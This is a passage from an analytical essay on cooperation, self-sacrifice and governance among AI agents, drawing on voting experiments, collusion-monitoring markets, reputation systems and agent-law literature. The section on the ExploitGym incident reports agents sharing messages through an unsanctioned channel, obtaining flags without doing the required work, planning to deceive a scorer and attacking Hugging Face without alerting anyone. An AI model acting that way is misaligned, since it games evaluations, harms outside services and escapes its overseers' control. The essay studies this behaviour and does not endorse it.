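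The ballots without a note are better evidence of what the models would do unprompted. On those ballots, the models consented to their own removal 4 per cent of the time when the lake could feed everyone, 8 per cent when it barely could and 34 per cent when it could not. These figures are averages across models that differed widely, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 never consented. There were only ten ballots per model for each state of the lake, half of them with extended reasoning. Without extended reasoning, the two Claude models gave the same answer every time they saw the same ballot.

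Reasoning at length made models more likely to vote for their own removal. Among the five models for which Rehm could match ballots, it changed 155 of these votes from no to yes and 44 from yes to no. In votes on a peer's removal, the changes nearly cancelled out, with 97 to yes and 80 to no. Longer reasoning slightly lowered approval when there was enough fish for everyone, so it does not seem to have made the models more inclined to sacrifice in general. It may have helped them recognize when a sacrifice was needed.

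Voters' support for removing a peer fell more when they were told that removal required a proven offence and a prior warning than when they were told that the peer would die. Rehm takes this as a sign that harm to a peer has little influence on these agents. But the proposed law broke the rule they were told about, which gave them a plain reason to refuse, whereas they might still have thought a death worth accepting to save four others. At least nine in ten ballots under every version reported some ethical concern, but this is weak evidence of how much that concern affected the votes, because the ballot asked about it directly.

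### Agents that risked their own scores

Nothing outside the game depended on these votes. The agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 had real tasks to complete, and some gave up their chance of completing them. OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examine the agents' messages and written reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

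OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. For perhaps a third of the programs this was impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They also believed, wrongly, that a scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had got its flag this way. So they began looking for a way to deceive the scorer, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

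The agents could learn some of what they wanted to know only if one of them put its own run at risk. To see how the scorer worked, an agent could set a "trip-wire", a script that would message the others when the scorer opened the file containing the flag. By then the agent would have submitted its answer and stopped running, so it could not use the information, and a fault in the script could make its run fail. One agent wrote "Still add" after noting that the results would be useless to it but useful to the shared pool.

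Other agents tried to shut down the program they were supposed to break into, to see whether the system would replace it with an easier one that the group had prepared. If that failed, they could not get the original back. One message told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer agreed. Another agent agreed to try to force a restart of its own container, the closed environment it worked in. It announced the test and sent no further messages, and after about ten minutes the others were warning everyone not to repeat it.

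The agents that took these risks often had little to lose. A leading agent appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that could not run much longer. Many volunteers also considered themselves "poisoned", meaning they had already seen their flag by an improper route and expected to fail whatever they did. One with a lot of running time left hesitated, then agreed because its own prospects might already be close to zero. Recruiters could be insistent, and one told a reluctant agent that its score was already worthless and that the result would save hundreds of others.

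These agents feared a check that OpenAI had not set up, so a poisoned agent could have submitted its calculated flag and passed. They gave up more than they thought, but their willingness should be judged by what they believed.

Given those beliefs, a slight concern for others would be enough. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected passes and the others would gain 3, so it should go ahead if it cares about each of them at least 1/150 as much as about itself. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of passing would have to care about each of them at least one-fifth as much as about itself.

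The agent that first proposed the trip-wires seems to have been in something like the second position. As its deadline approached, it estimated that a more ambitious version had perhaps a 20 per cent chance of harming its own task, for very little benefit, and it deleted the script minutes before submitting.

Wijk and colleagues give no count of the sacrifices, so we cannot tell how common they were. The investigators had six days to examine about 1,300 very long records and left much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They warn that these agents may have selected and summarised episodes too charitably.

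### Four explanations

The simplest explanation, that the agents expected something in return, does not seem to cover every case. An agent that shares a discovery may well get a useful one back, and some agents made explicit bargains, such as keeping watch over each other's files, but these were rare. An agent whose run is about to end cannot receive anything in return, and the trip-wires reported only after the agents that set them had stopped.

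A subtler version of this explanation is that agents expect to gain from the scheme before they know who will have to take the risk. Suppose 100 agents each have a 10 per cent chance of passing, and one sacrifice would raise the chance of the other 99 to 30 per cent. If they drew lots to decide who made the sacrifice, each would start with a chance of nearly 30 per cent, so even selfish agents should want the scheme. But the loser would still have no selfish reason to go through with it. In the actual case, the agents had no binding agreement and no penalty for backing out, and the recruiters chose those with the least to lose instead of drawing lots. An expected return may explain much of the sharing, but it cannot explain the final acts unless the agents were also disposed to keep to a scheme that no longer benefited them.

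Cooperative training could have produced that disposition. When several agents train on a collective reward, one might give up a 20 per cent chance of solving its own problem to raise the chances of four others by 10 percentage points each. This would increase the group's expected score by 0.2, so training would reinforce the choice, and the habit might persist in a test where agents don't share a score. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI has said it believes that training agents to work together led some to collaborate through unofficial channels during training.

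Neither statement shows that the agents had shared a reward. They might instead have learned to carry out tasks assigned by a coordinating agent, in which case they would make sacrifices mainly when told to. One agent's reasoning that it should "obey collective" fits this explanation, but agents set the earliest trip-wires without any recruiter, after reading another agent's suggestion. Avalon-M1, the company of copies trained on a collective reward, only partly supports the shared-reward explanation, because its agents became more helpful to colleagues but no more generous in the public goods game. A proper test would compare models with and without cooperative training in the same situation. The investigation did not cover training, and OpenAI has withdrawn the unreleased model that made up about 95 per cent of the agents involved.

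The agents may have regarded one another as parts of a single self, though apparently not fully. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, and an agent that identified with all of them would hardly see losing one run as a sacrifice. They often wrote of "the collective", and some were thrilled to discover the others. But they also kept separate names and mailboxes, argued over who controlled shared files, and eventually signed messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. The volunteer with a great deal of running time left contrasted the benefit to the team with the loss of "our chance", meaning its own, whereas an agent that fully identified with the swarm would have had no reason to hesitate over that loss.

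A general disposition to help fits more of the evidence. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, sometimes called their behaviour altruistic, and did not noticeably try to free ride. But they showed much less concern for anyone outside the group. Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, yet few held back on ethical grounds, and none alerted a human. Helping each other was rarely their main aim either. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, the investigators' classifier found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours.

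These explanations can be combined, since training may have made the agents helpful to their peers or ready to think of themselves as a group. The best-supported account is that many agents were willing to help other agents they could see, and some extended this willingness to their own runs when they believed they had little left to lose. Training is a plausible source of that willingness, but nobody has shown that it is.

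### What stays the same when the question changes

The same model will volunteer to leave or refuse depending on how the ballot is worded. Rehm concludes from this that there is almost no stable disposition to discover, which is right about the level of consent, but some tendencies held up well. When the lake could feed everyone, consent rates under the duty note and the self-interest note differed by no more than nine percentage points, so even a strong appeal to duty rarely persuaded agents to leave for nothing. In seven of the eight models, agents that had written a law were less likely to support it when it applied to them than when it applied to a peer. The volunteers at OpenAI likewise tended to weigh what the group would learn against what they still stood to lose.

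An agent can therefore respond consistently to gains and losses without having a settled view of how much its own survival should count against the group's. Ballot instructions or a persistent recruiter can supply that view. People's choices also depend on how a question is put, and Rehm had no human voters to compare with the models, so the ballots cannot show whether models are easier to sway than people. The most revealing test would be to ask agents to give up good prospects of their own, without telling them what to value or pressing them to agree, but neither case included it.

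## Which human devices carry over to AI agents?

Monitors, rising penalties, reputations, votes, expulsion and drawing lots all rely on each person having a single, lasting identity and something to lose. A villager near Mount Fuji had one body and one name, kept both for life, and would have suffered if he had lost his place in the village. An AI agent may have none of this. Its owner can start ten more like it in a minute, delete it with little loss, or replace the model behind its name overnight.

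### Being watched and having something to lose

Monitoring requires somebody to see what agents do and to know who did it. AI agents are easier to observe than people because software can record every message and action, though somebody still has to read the records. It is harder to establish who was behind an action, because an agent's actions don't reveal who set it to work. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) therefore proposes tools for tying actions to particular agents and people, and *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* lists attribution among the open problems.

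A penalty deters an agent only if it makes the agent do worse at its objective. A fine should matter to a trading agent that seeks profit, but an agent told to finish a task whatever the expense may pay the fine from its owner's account and carry on. Penalties that rise with each offence also work only if the same agent remains in place, because a replacement starts again with a warning.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Institutional AI* that human institutions also draw on moral commitment, emotion and concern for reputation. AI systems may lack reliable versions of these, so their proposal relies entirely on formal penalties. The lack would matter because resentment probably led the Zurich students to pay to punish free riders, and a group without it may need to appoint someone to punish them.

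### Twenty honest trades or a new name

Reputation systems need agents to keep the same name. In the marketplace simulation by Ng and Shen, each agent's score started at 1. After every trade, the new score was 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the agent had delivered. An agent that cheated five times in a row would fall to 0.59 and need 20 honest trades to climb back to 0.95. If it could register under a new name, it would be back at 1 immediately.

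In that market, making a unit of a good costs 1 and consuming a unit the agent needs is worth 3. An honest swap therefore earns 2, while taking a unit without making one earns 3. If everyone shuns known cheats, an agent that cheats gains an extra 1 once and then loses 2 on every later trade. But if a new name costs less than 1, an agent can cheat under a new name every time and always earn more than an honest one. Ng and Shen gave their agents no way to change names, so the weak results for reputation in their market must have another cause.

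The group could charge more than 1 for a name, or give newcomers a low score until they have earned a better one. Both measures also burden honest newcomers. Tying each agent to a person or company with a verified identity would avoid that burden, but the owner could still change the model, and then the agent's record would be a poor guide to its behaviour. If a new agent is a copy of a familiar model, others can judge it by how earlier copies behaved.

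Exclusion fails in the same way if the agent can return without being recognized. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how this has happened on the internet. Websites used to publish a file in which they asked automated programs to keep out of certain pages, and most programs complied. Some early AI agents ignored the file and hid identifying information. Many sites then began to treat all automated visitors as malicious, and developers found ways around each new barrier. The barriers now also block agents acting for people who are entitled to use the site.

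Pattison and colleagues propose that agents declare their purpose and who authorised them, that sites disclose how they treat agents, and that restrictions target concrete harms. The declaration would give a site someone to hold responsible, but only if the site could check it, because a dishonest agent would lie.

### Votes and lots among copies

Suppose nine people each send one agent to vote on a catch limit, and the limit passes five to four. If one person on the losing side had started two more copies of her agent before the vote, the limit would have failed six to five without her persuading anyone. Giving each person one vote would prevent this, but the group would have to know which agents belonged to the same person.

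Copies can also make a vote less informative even when nobody is cheating. If 11 voters each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. If the voters are instead copies that always reach the same answer, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time.

People may also obey a rule more readily because they voted for it, as Dal Bó and his co-authors found. It is unclear whether AI agents do the same. Ng and Shen's agents voted on how their mediator should work, but the researchers did not compare this mediator with an identical one imposed from outside.

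Copies can also distort a lottery. If ten people each enter one agent for a prize, each person has a 1 in 10 chance of winning, but if one of them enters ten copies, that person's chance rises to 10 in 19. When the lottery assigns a burden, extra copies make their owner more likely to be picked. But the owner may hardly mind losing one agent out of ten, while someone with a single agent would lose their only one.

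### What software makes easier

Monitoring and enforcement are in some ways easier with AI agents than with people. An overseer can often read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, though the reasoning may leave out the real reason for a choice. Software can also carry out a rule automatically, as with the removal laws in Rehm's fishery. But code is only as fair as the person or agent who wrote it, and it makes no exceptions that its author didn't foresee. For example, a program would have fined the Japanese villagers who cut poles early to save their vegetables.

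Designers can also give an agent a prosocial weight, though each owner has a reason to choose a selfish agent.

Identical copies of an agent may have a reason to cooperate without any contract. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma are certain to make the same choice, they can only get 2 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a sound reason to cooperate, since neither player's choice causes the other's. The reasoning also requires the copies to be alike in the relevant way and to know it. The groups that emptied the lake in GovSim were copies of a single model, so similarity alone is not enough.

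### A market with a public rulebook

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish a norm, which sets out what agents should do, from a rule, which adds a penalty for disobeying. They argue that prompts and training supply only norms, which a capable agent may ignore when they conflict with its goals. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. They tried to stop two agents from cooperating at other people's expense.

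Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products. The experiment was meant to replicate an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity on sale. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If the firms compete, both products sell for about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800, a gain of 356. The customers for each product lose 444.

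The institution works as follows:

1. Before the first round, the software publishes a file called the manifest. It lists the standings a firm can have, chiefly active, warned, fined and suspended, and what moves a firm from one to another. This map of standings and moves is the governance graph.
2. In every round, a program called the Oracle checks the public market data. It looks for firms that change their output together, output that stays suspiciously similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model, so the firms cannot talk it round.
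3. If the Oracle finds enough evidence, a second program, the Controller, changes the firm's standing. It can make only the moves listed in the manifest, and it enters each one in a permanent log.
4. Penalties rise from a warning, which costs nothing, to fines of 35, 75 and then 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm cannot produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds.
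5. Firms can recover their standing. Warnings and suspensions expire, and two rounds of improvement earn a credit that reduces the fine by one level.

The penalties deter a profit-seeking firm if the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is at least the gain from colluding. A fine of 35 per cent would cost a colluding firm 630, which is enough to deter it if the chance of a fine is above 56 per cent. With a fine of 75 per cent, a 26 per cent chance is enough.

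The researchers compared three versions of the market, one with the governance graph, one without rules, and one with a ban on collusion in the prompt. They ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
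| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |

The graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban did little overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Without rules, mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so the firms evidently didn't need to reason alike to collude.

The threat of penalties alone did not stop collusion. The Controller issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning, fine or suspension. Some of the improvement may also have come from feedback, because firms under the graph received a notice every round about their standing and how to improve it, while firms under the ban saw only a fixed text.

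A bigger concern is that the collusion score measures specialisation and concentration, two of the things the Oracle penalised. The firms may have learned to avoid those signs without competing much harder, and the researchers acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds. The firms also could not escape their records by closing and reopening under another name.

### Eight ways to run a marketplace

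Ng and Shen adapted the governance graph for their market and compared it with seven other arrangements. The table shows what the average honest agent earned in each. The cheating programs began arriving in round 51, and all 16 were present for the last 50 rounds.

| | First 50 rounds, no added cheats | Last 50 rounds, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
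| Cutting ties and finding new partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Top-down rules | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Penalties imposed by other agents | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Top-down rules made no difference at first, but they kept earnings steady as the cheats arrived. They also produced the most equal earnings. Two of the four things the rules penalised were producing too little and trading too little, so they may have helped partly by keeping agents busy.

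Penalties imposed by other agents did worst. An agent could spend 1 to take 3 from another, and Ng and Shen blame the poor result on second-order free riding, where agents leave the punishing to others. I doubt this is the whole explanation. If nobody had punished anyone, the agents should have earned about as much as those that could only talk. Instead they earned little more than half as much, even before the researchers added any cheats. Either some agents were spending heavily on punishment, or having the option distracted them from trading.

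Ng and Shen then tried to break the mediated market with saboteurs run by a language model. The most damaging saboteurs cited real trades from the public record and invented motives for them, such as a partner saving its best prices for somebody else. Honest agents could check the trades but not the motives, and they earned 13 per cent less than they had with the simple cheats. With the first and clumsiest saboteurs, honest agents earned 14 per cent more. Each attack ran only once, so chance could account for much of either change.

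### Learning what nobody wrote down

Written rules leave gaps. Suppose a shop's purchasing agent has instructions about price, quality and delivery, and then a court finds that one of its suppliers has evaded tax. A human buyer would consider what people around her would think if she kept buying from that supplier. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* that AI agents need the same ability, because no owner can foresee every such case and because norms vary between communities and change too often for training to fix them in advance. They call it normative competence, the ability to notice disapproval, work out which behaviour caused it, and adjust.

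They also want agents to help enforce norms. People stay honest partly because others refuse to deal with cheats. If AI buyers will deal with anyone who offers a good price, cheats lose less business, and the norm weakens among people too. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) likewise warns that agents that don't recognize norms could weaken the informal understandings people rely on.

An agent may read a group's norms perfectly and still not know whether they deserve support. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) notes that a group can sustain almost any arbitrary rule by punishing those who break it. In Muscat and Athens, some students punished the people who contributed most. An agent that learned from these students might contribute less, or join in the punishing. Hadfield and colleagues propose that agents consult democratically controlled institutions, such as citizens' juries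 that rule on doubtful cases. The result then depends on how good those institutions are, and the agent must still recognise which of them has authority over it.

I find this more troubling than the argument in Sarma's *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) that norms cannot govern language models trained on human feedback, because such systems only optimise. Normative competence, as Hadfield and colleagues define it, requires an agent to predict and avoid punishment, which an optimiser can do. Hadfield and colleagues also hope that agents will keep to norms when nobody is likely to punish them, and Sarma's argument is stronger against that hope.

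Current models are not good at inferring norms. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put an agent into simulated places, such as a café, where a hidden and deliberately pointless rule applied. People might have to leave by a particular door or queue in a zigzag, and a red cross marked anyone who broke the rule. The agent had 200 steps to work out the rule before being tested in new situations, where the shortest route always broke it. The best model finished its task without breaking the rule in 55.3 per cent of tests.

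The models sometimes learned from their own penalties but learned little from seeing others penalised. If that holds outside the simulation, deterring agents will take more enforcement than deterring people. The Japanese villagers could learn from seeing a neighbour fined a bottle of saké, but each of these agents might have to be caught before it changed its behaviour.

Wynn and colleagues found a different weakness. In their experiment, a newcomer joined a group that was answering exam questions. The group shared its reasoning only with those who followed an unstated rule, such as using a particular symbol. Newcomers that only remembered past exchanges mostly failed to learn the rule. They did better with an added component for working out norms, as agents did in the earlier simulation in *Normative Modules* (2024). But when the group also had irrelevant habits, such as using a made-up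 word, the newcomers copied those too, even when the researchers penalised them for it.

The table compares the devices.

| Device | What it needs | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Visible actions that others can trace to someone | Programs spotted signs of collusion in public market data; tracing agents to their owners is an open problem |
| Rising penalties | Something to lose, and the same offender next time | Severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6% of runs (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) |
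| Reputation | A lasting name | Some benefit in CoopEval, none in the marketplace (Ng and Shen) |
| Voting | One vote each, independent judgement, respect for the result | Fishing groups with elected leaders did better than leaderless ones (Faulkner and colleagues); the effect of choosing a rule is unclear |
| Exclusion | No return in disguise, and a group worth staying in | Second of eight in the marketplace; an arms race on the web (Pattison and colleagues) |
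| Lots | One ticket each, and a loser who complies | Most underwater crews lost enough members in time, but two failed when agents picked by lot stayed aboard (Zarov and colleagues) |
| Unwritten norms | Learning from what the group punishes | The best model succeeded in 55.3% of tests (Li and colleagues) |

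## Whose interests are given up when an agent works for someone?

In the Hugging Face incident, some agents gave up their own chances of passing a test. But an agent at work usually has nothing of its own to give up. If it lets another bidder win, pays into a shared fund or gives away a place in a queue, the money, time or place belongs to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The agent is then no more generous than an employee who donates her employer's money.

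Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two standards for an agent that works for someone. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of how this affects others, and socially aligned if it takes into account everyone it affects. One of their examples is a recommendation system that keeps people engaged on a social network, as its developer wants, but also makes politics more polarised.

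### The dilemma moves up a level

Suppose four users each send an agent with 20 tokens to play the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. A loyal agent keeps all 20 to get its user as many tokens as it can, while a group-minded agent contributes all 20 to raise the group's total. Whatever the other three users choose, a user ends up with 12 more tokens if she picks a loyal agent. All four therefore pick loyal agents and end with 20 tokens each, although they would have had 32 each with group-minded agents.

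Building agents that care about the group does not remove the dilemma if users can choose other agents. Companies that sell agents would face the same pressure. If one company supplies group-minded agents to two of the users and a rival supplies loyal agents to the other two, the first company's customers end with 16 tokens each and the rival's with 36 each. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, users tended to copy higher earners, and in large groups most ended up with selfish agents.

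In some games, users do better by choosing an agent that is harsher than they are. In the game of chicken, a user whose agent visibly never gives way can expect a sensible opponent to yield. But the other user can choose the same agent, and then both users get nothing.

### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found that what people want from other people's machines conflicts with what they want from their own. They ran six online surveys of Americans about self-driving cars that cannot avoid killing someone. In one survey of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

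People were less keen to buy such a car. When they imagined riding in it with a family member, their median likelihood of buying it was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would always protect its passengers. A different group divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people, but 33 as a car to buy themselves.

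People have a selfish reason to want everyone's car to sacrifice its passenger when that would save more people. Suppose an accident involves one passenger and ten pedestrians, and a person is equally likely to be any of the eleven. Her chance of dying is 10 in 11 if the car protects its passenger and 1 in 11 if it swerves. But this reasoning won't comfort a passenger who is about to die, and it is weaker for someone who drives everywhere and seldom walks.

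The participants mostly opposed a law that would require all cars to minimise deaths. They rated their likelihood of buying a self-driving car at a median of 21 with such a law and 59 without it. Bonnefon and his co-authors concluded that the law might lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. For example, if self-driving cars would prevent 900 deaths a year and the law would prevent five more each year, it would take 180 years to make up for a one-year delay.

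The surveys are better evidence of the conflict than of its size. The participants were not a representative sample, earned 25 cents each, and were not actually buying a car. Every death in the scenarios was also certain, whereas a real car would have to act on rough probabilities. The researchers warned that they had measured opinion at the start of a public debate.

### What people tell their agents to do

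When people choose or program an agent in an experiment, they often make it more cooperative than the theory suggests. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) put people in groups of six and gave each person 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reached 120 units by the end, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90 per cent chance that they would all lose it.

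Some participants played the game themselves. Others chose one of five simple agents or programmed their own, and could not change the agent once the game began. The last set of groups each had three people and three agents taken from earlier successful groups.

| Who played | Number of groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 67% |
| Agents that people chose | 15 | 87% |
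| Agents that people programmed | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 69% |

With so few groups, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Selfish players also sometimes gain by contributing in this game. If the other five have each given 20 units, a player who also gives 20 keeps her other 20 for certain. If she gives nothing, the group misses the target and she has a 10 per cent chance of keeping 40, or 4 on average. A perfectly loyal agent would therefore also contribute if it expected the others to give their share.

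A larger experiment gave mixed results. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, studied 115 groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a 50 per cent chance of losing everything if the group missed it. With these odds, a player whose contribution decides whether the group reaches the target does equally well, on average, by giving 20 units or nothing. When players could give 0, 2 or 4 units per round, groups that used agents contributed more than groups that played directly. When players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, contributions did not differ significantly, but groups that used agents reached the target significantly less often than groups that played directly, 91 per cent of which succeeded.

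People who play directly can contribute more when the account is about to fall short, while a program written in advance may raise too much or fall just short. In the first game, agents limited to three choices raised an average of 92 units when they needed only 80. Earnings were also more unequal among people who used agents than among those who played for themselves.

Programming an agent helps because the user commits to a plan before anyone has provoked or disappointed her. Celso de Melo and colleagues reported in 2019 that people cooperated more in a social dilemma when they programmed machines to act for them. But Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe another study by de Melo's group, in which people who wrote down in advance what they would do in each situation behaved as fairly as those who programmed an agent. The benefit may therefore come more from planning ahead than from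 using a machine.

In other experiments, delegation had the opposite effect. When people could choose someone else to decide how much of their money to donate, they tended to choose whoever would give least, and donations fell. Those agents were human, but people have also written trading and negotiation programs that acted more selfishly than people do when they bargain in person. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the overall effect of delegation on cooperation as an open question.

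These findings may be compatible. A donation is a loss to the person who makes it, while a contribution to a shared target may protect the rest of her money. The same user could sensibly want an agent that donates little but contributes to shared targets.

The experiments also provide little evidence about agents that give way without being asked, because every agent did what its user had chosen. Users may also misjudge one another's agents. In the mixed groups that failed, 80 per cent of the people thought humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. Someone who expects other people's agents to be selfish has less reason to choose a generous one.

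### When obedience is not enough

An agent can fail its user by disregarding her wishes, but users can also do badly even when every agent follows its own user's wishes perfectly. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, call the first a control problem and the second a cooperation problem. In their example, two self-driving cars can each take a motorway or a scenic road along the beach. Both cars are built to value speed and comfort, but the first passenger would rather see the beach. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the cars and to their passengers, with the first car or passenger listed first.

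| First car's road, second car's road | Value to the cars | Value to the passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway, beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach, beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers get 2 and 3. If the cars had their passengers' preferences instead, the first could take the beach road and the second the motorway, giving the passengers 4 and 6, so better control would be enough here.

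Perfect loyalty would not help in the public goods game, where four loyal agents leave their users with 20 tokens instead of 32. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be almost as large as the game's payoffs allow, even if every agent shares its principal's preferences and always makes its best choice. Suppose two principals get 100 each if their agents cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 101 for its principal and leaves the other with nothing. Loyal agents will both defect, so each principal gets 1 instead of 100.

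Both kinds of failure can come from preferences or from ability. A car might have its passenger's preferences right but miscalculate the route, and two cars that would both gain by separating might fail to agree on which road each should take. Better communication would solve the failure to agree, but not a conflict in which each car prefers to have the motorway to itself.

A group-minded agent deals with a cooperation problem by creating a control problem, because it no longer does what is best for its user. In the public goods game, every user gains if all four agents are group-minded, but if only one is, its user loses. Which result a user can expect depends on how users choose their agents in response to one another, which Sourbut and colleagues do not focus on.

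### Loyalty within the law

Riedl and Desai explain in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that under American agency law, an agent owes a duty of loyalty to its principal, the person it acts for. Everything the agent does in that role must be for the principal's benefit. If a principal sends an agent to buy 100 parts for $10,000 and the agent finds them for $9,000, the agent cannot bill the principal for $10,000 and keep the difference.

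When the agent is software, the company that runs it may be the one that profits. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent told to find an item for under $500. It finds one for $425 and another for $450, and buys the $450 one because the company has a deal with the seller. The user would lose the same $25 if the agent gave the money to a good cause, and she may not be able to tell where it went. This is a strong practical argument for loyalty to the user, since a company could claim that almost any diversion of its users' money serves a wider benefit.

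The duty has limits. A principal cannot authorise an agent to break the law, so a loyal car still stops for an ambulance where the law requires it. The law also gives an agent some discretion to do what it reasonably understands the task to require. A user who sends an agent to book a table probably wouldn't mind if it accepted a time 15 minutes later so that a larger party could fit in, but she probably would mind if it gave up the only table available.

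Human agents have a personal reason to respect the limits they are given. An agent who spends $150 when told to spend no more than $100 may have to pay the extra $50. Software has no money of its own and cannot go to prison, so the law has to hold some person or company responsible instead.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy* (2024) proposes that agents serve their users faithfully and negotiate with one another to reach wider agreement. That suits the public goods game, where all four users could gain from a deal. But a loyal agent has no reason to accept an uncompensated loss for its user, and people without an agent may be left out of the deal.

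### Agents as trustees

An agent can also disregard its user's request because it expects something else to serve her better. Political theorists call a representative who does what voters want a delegate, and one who uses his own judgement a trustee. A trustee working for a fishing skipper might keep to a catch limit she wanted to break, because she would earn more over ten years if the stock survived.

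In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested both roles with four language models and the biographies of 100 invented American voters. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As trustees, they estimated how much the person would gain or lose from it in the short and long term, and the researchers calculated a vote from the estimates.

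When the long term counted heavily, the trustees moved closer to expert opinion on subjects where experts largely agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent among delegates to nearly 100 per cent among trustees. But on disputed subjects, the trustees moved towards the model's default position, the one it took when it was not representing anybody. Support for increasing immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. Across the disputed policies, GPT-4o's votes matched its default position 63 per cent of the time as a delegate and 83 per cent as a trustee.

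The models' default positions also matched expert opinion on every subject where experts agreed. The gain in expertise and the increase in bias may therefore both come from the models substituting their own views for the voter's. Such a trustee would also be poorly suited to getting someone to make a sacrifice that won't be repaid, because it is still supposed to act in her interests. It could justify the sacrifice only by persuading itself that she would benefit.

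### What developers tell their models

Companies that build language models publish rules about how their models should treat people other than the user. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, separates principals, whose instructions the model should follow within limits, from others whose interests it should merely consider. A Claude model that negotiates for someone should be honest and considerate towards the other side, but should not represent that side's interests. When the business that deploys the model and a user disagree, the model should normally follow the business, unless doing so would significantly harm third parties.

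Anthropic also wants the model to say openly when it won't do part of a task, rather than quietly doing it badly. An agent would break this rule if it secretly bargained less hard because the other side was poorer, but it could openly decline to make an abusive demand.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar arrangement, in which a chain of command determines whose instructions a model follows when instructions conflict. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own initiative. It also wants its models to avoid contributing to serious harm to others. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks models to control the side effects of their actions and stay within the bounds of their task.

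Under both sets of rules, a model can refuse to hurt people, but it has no general permission to spend its user's money wherever someone else would gain more. This protects users and outsiders from the worst abuses but does little about social dilemmas, where the harm is often many small effects added together. On the short road described earlier, one more car delayed each of the others by less than four seconds. That delay did no driver significant harm, so an agent following these rules could still take the short road, and so could every other agent.

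### Consent, compensation, common rules and liability

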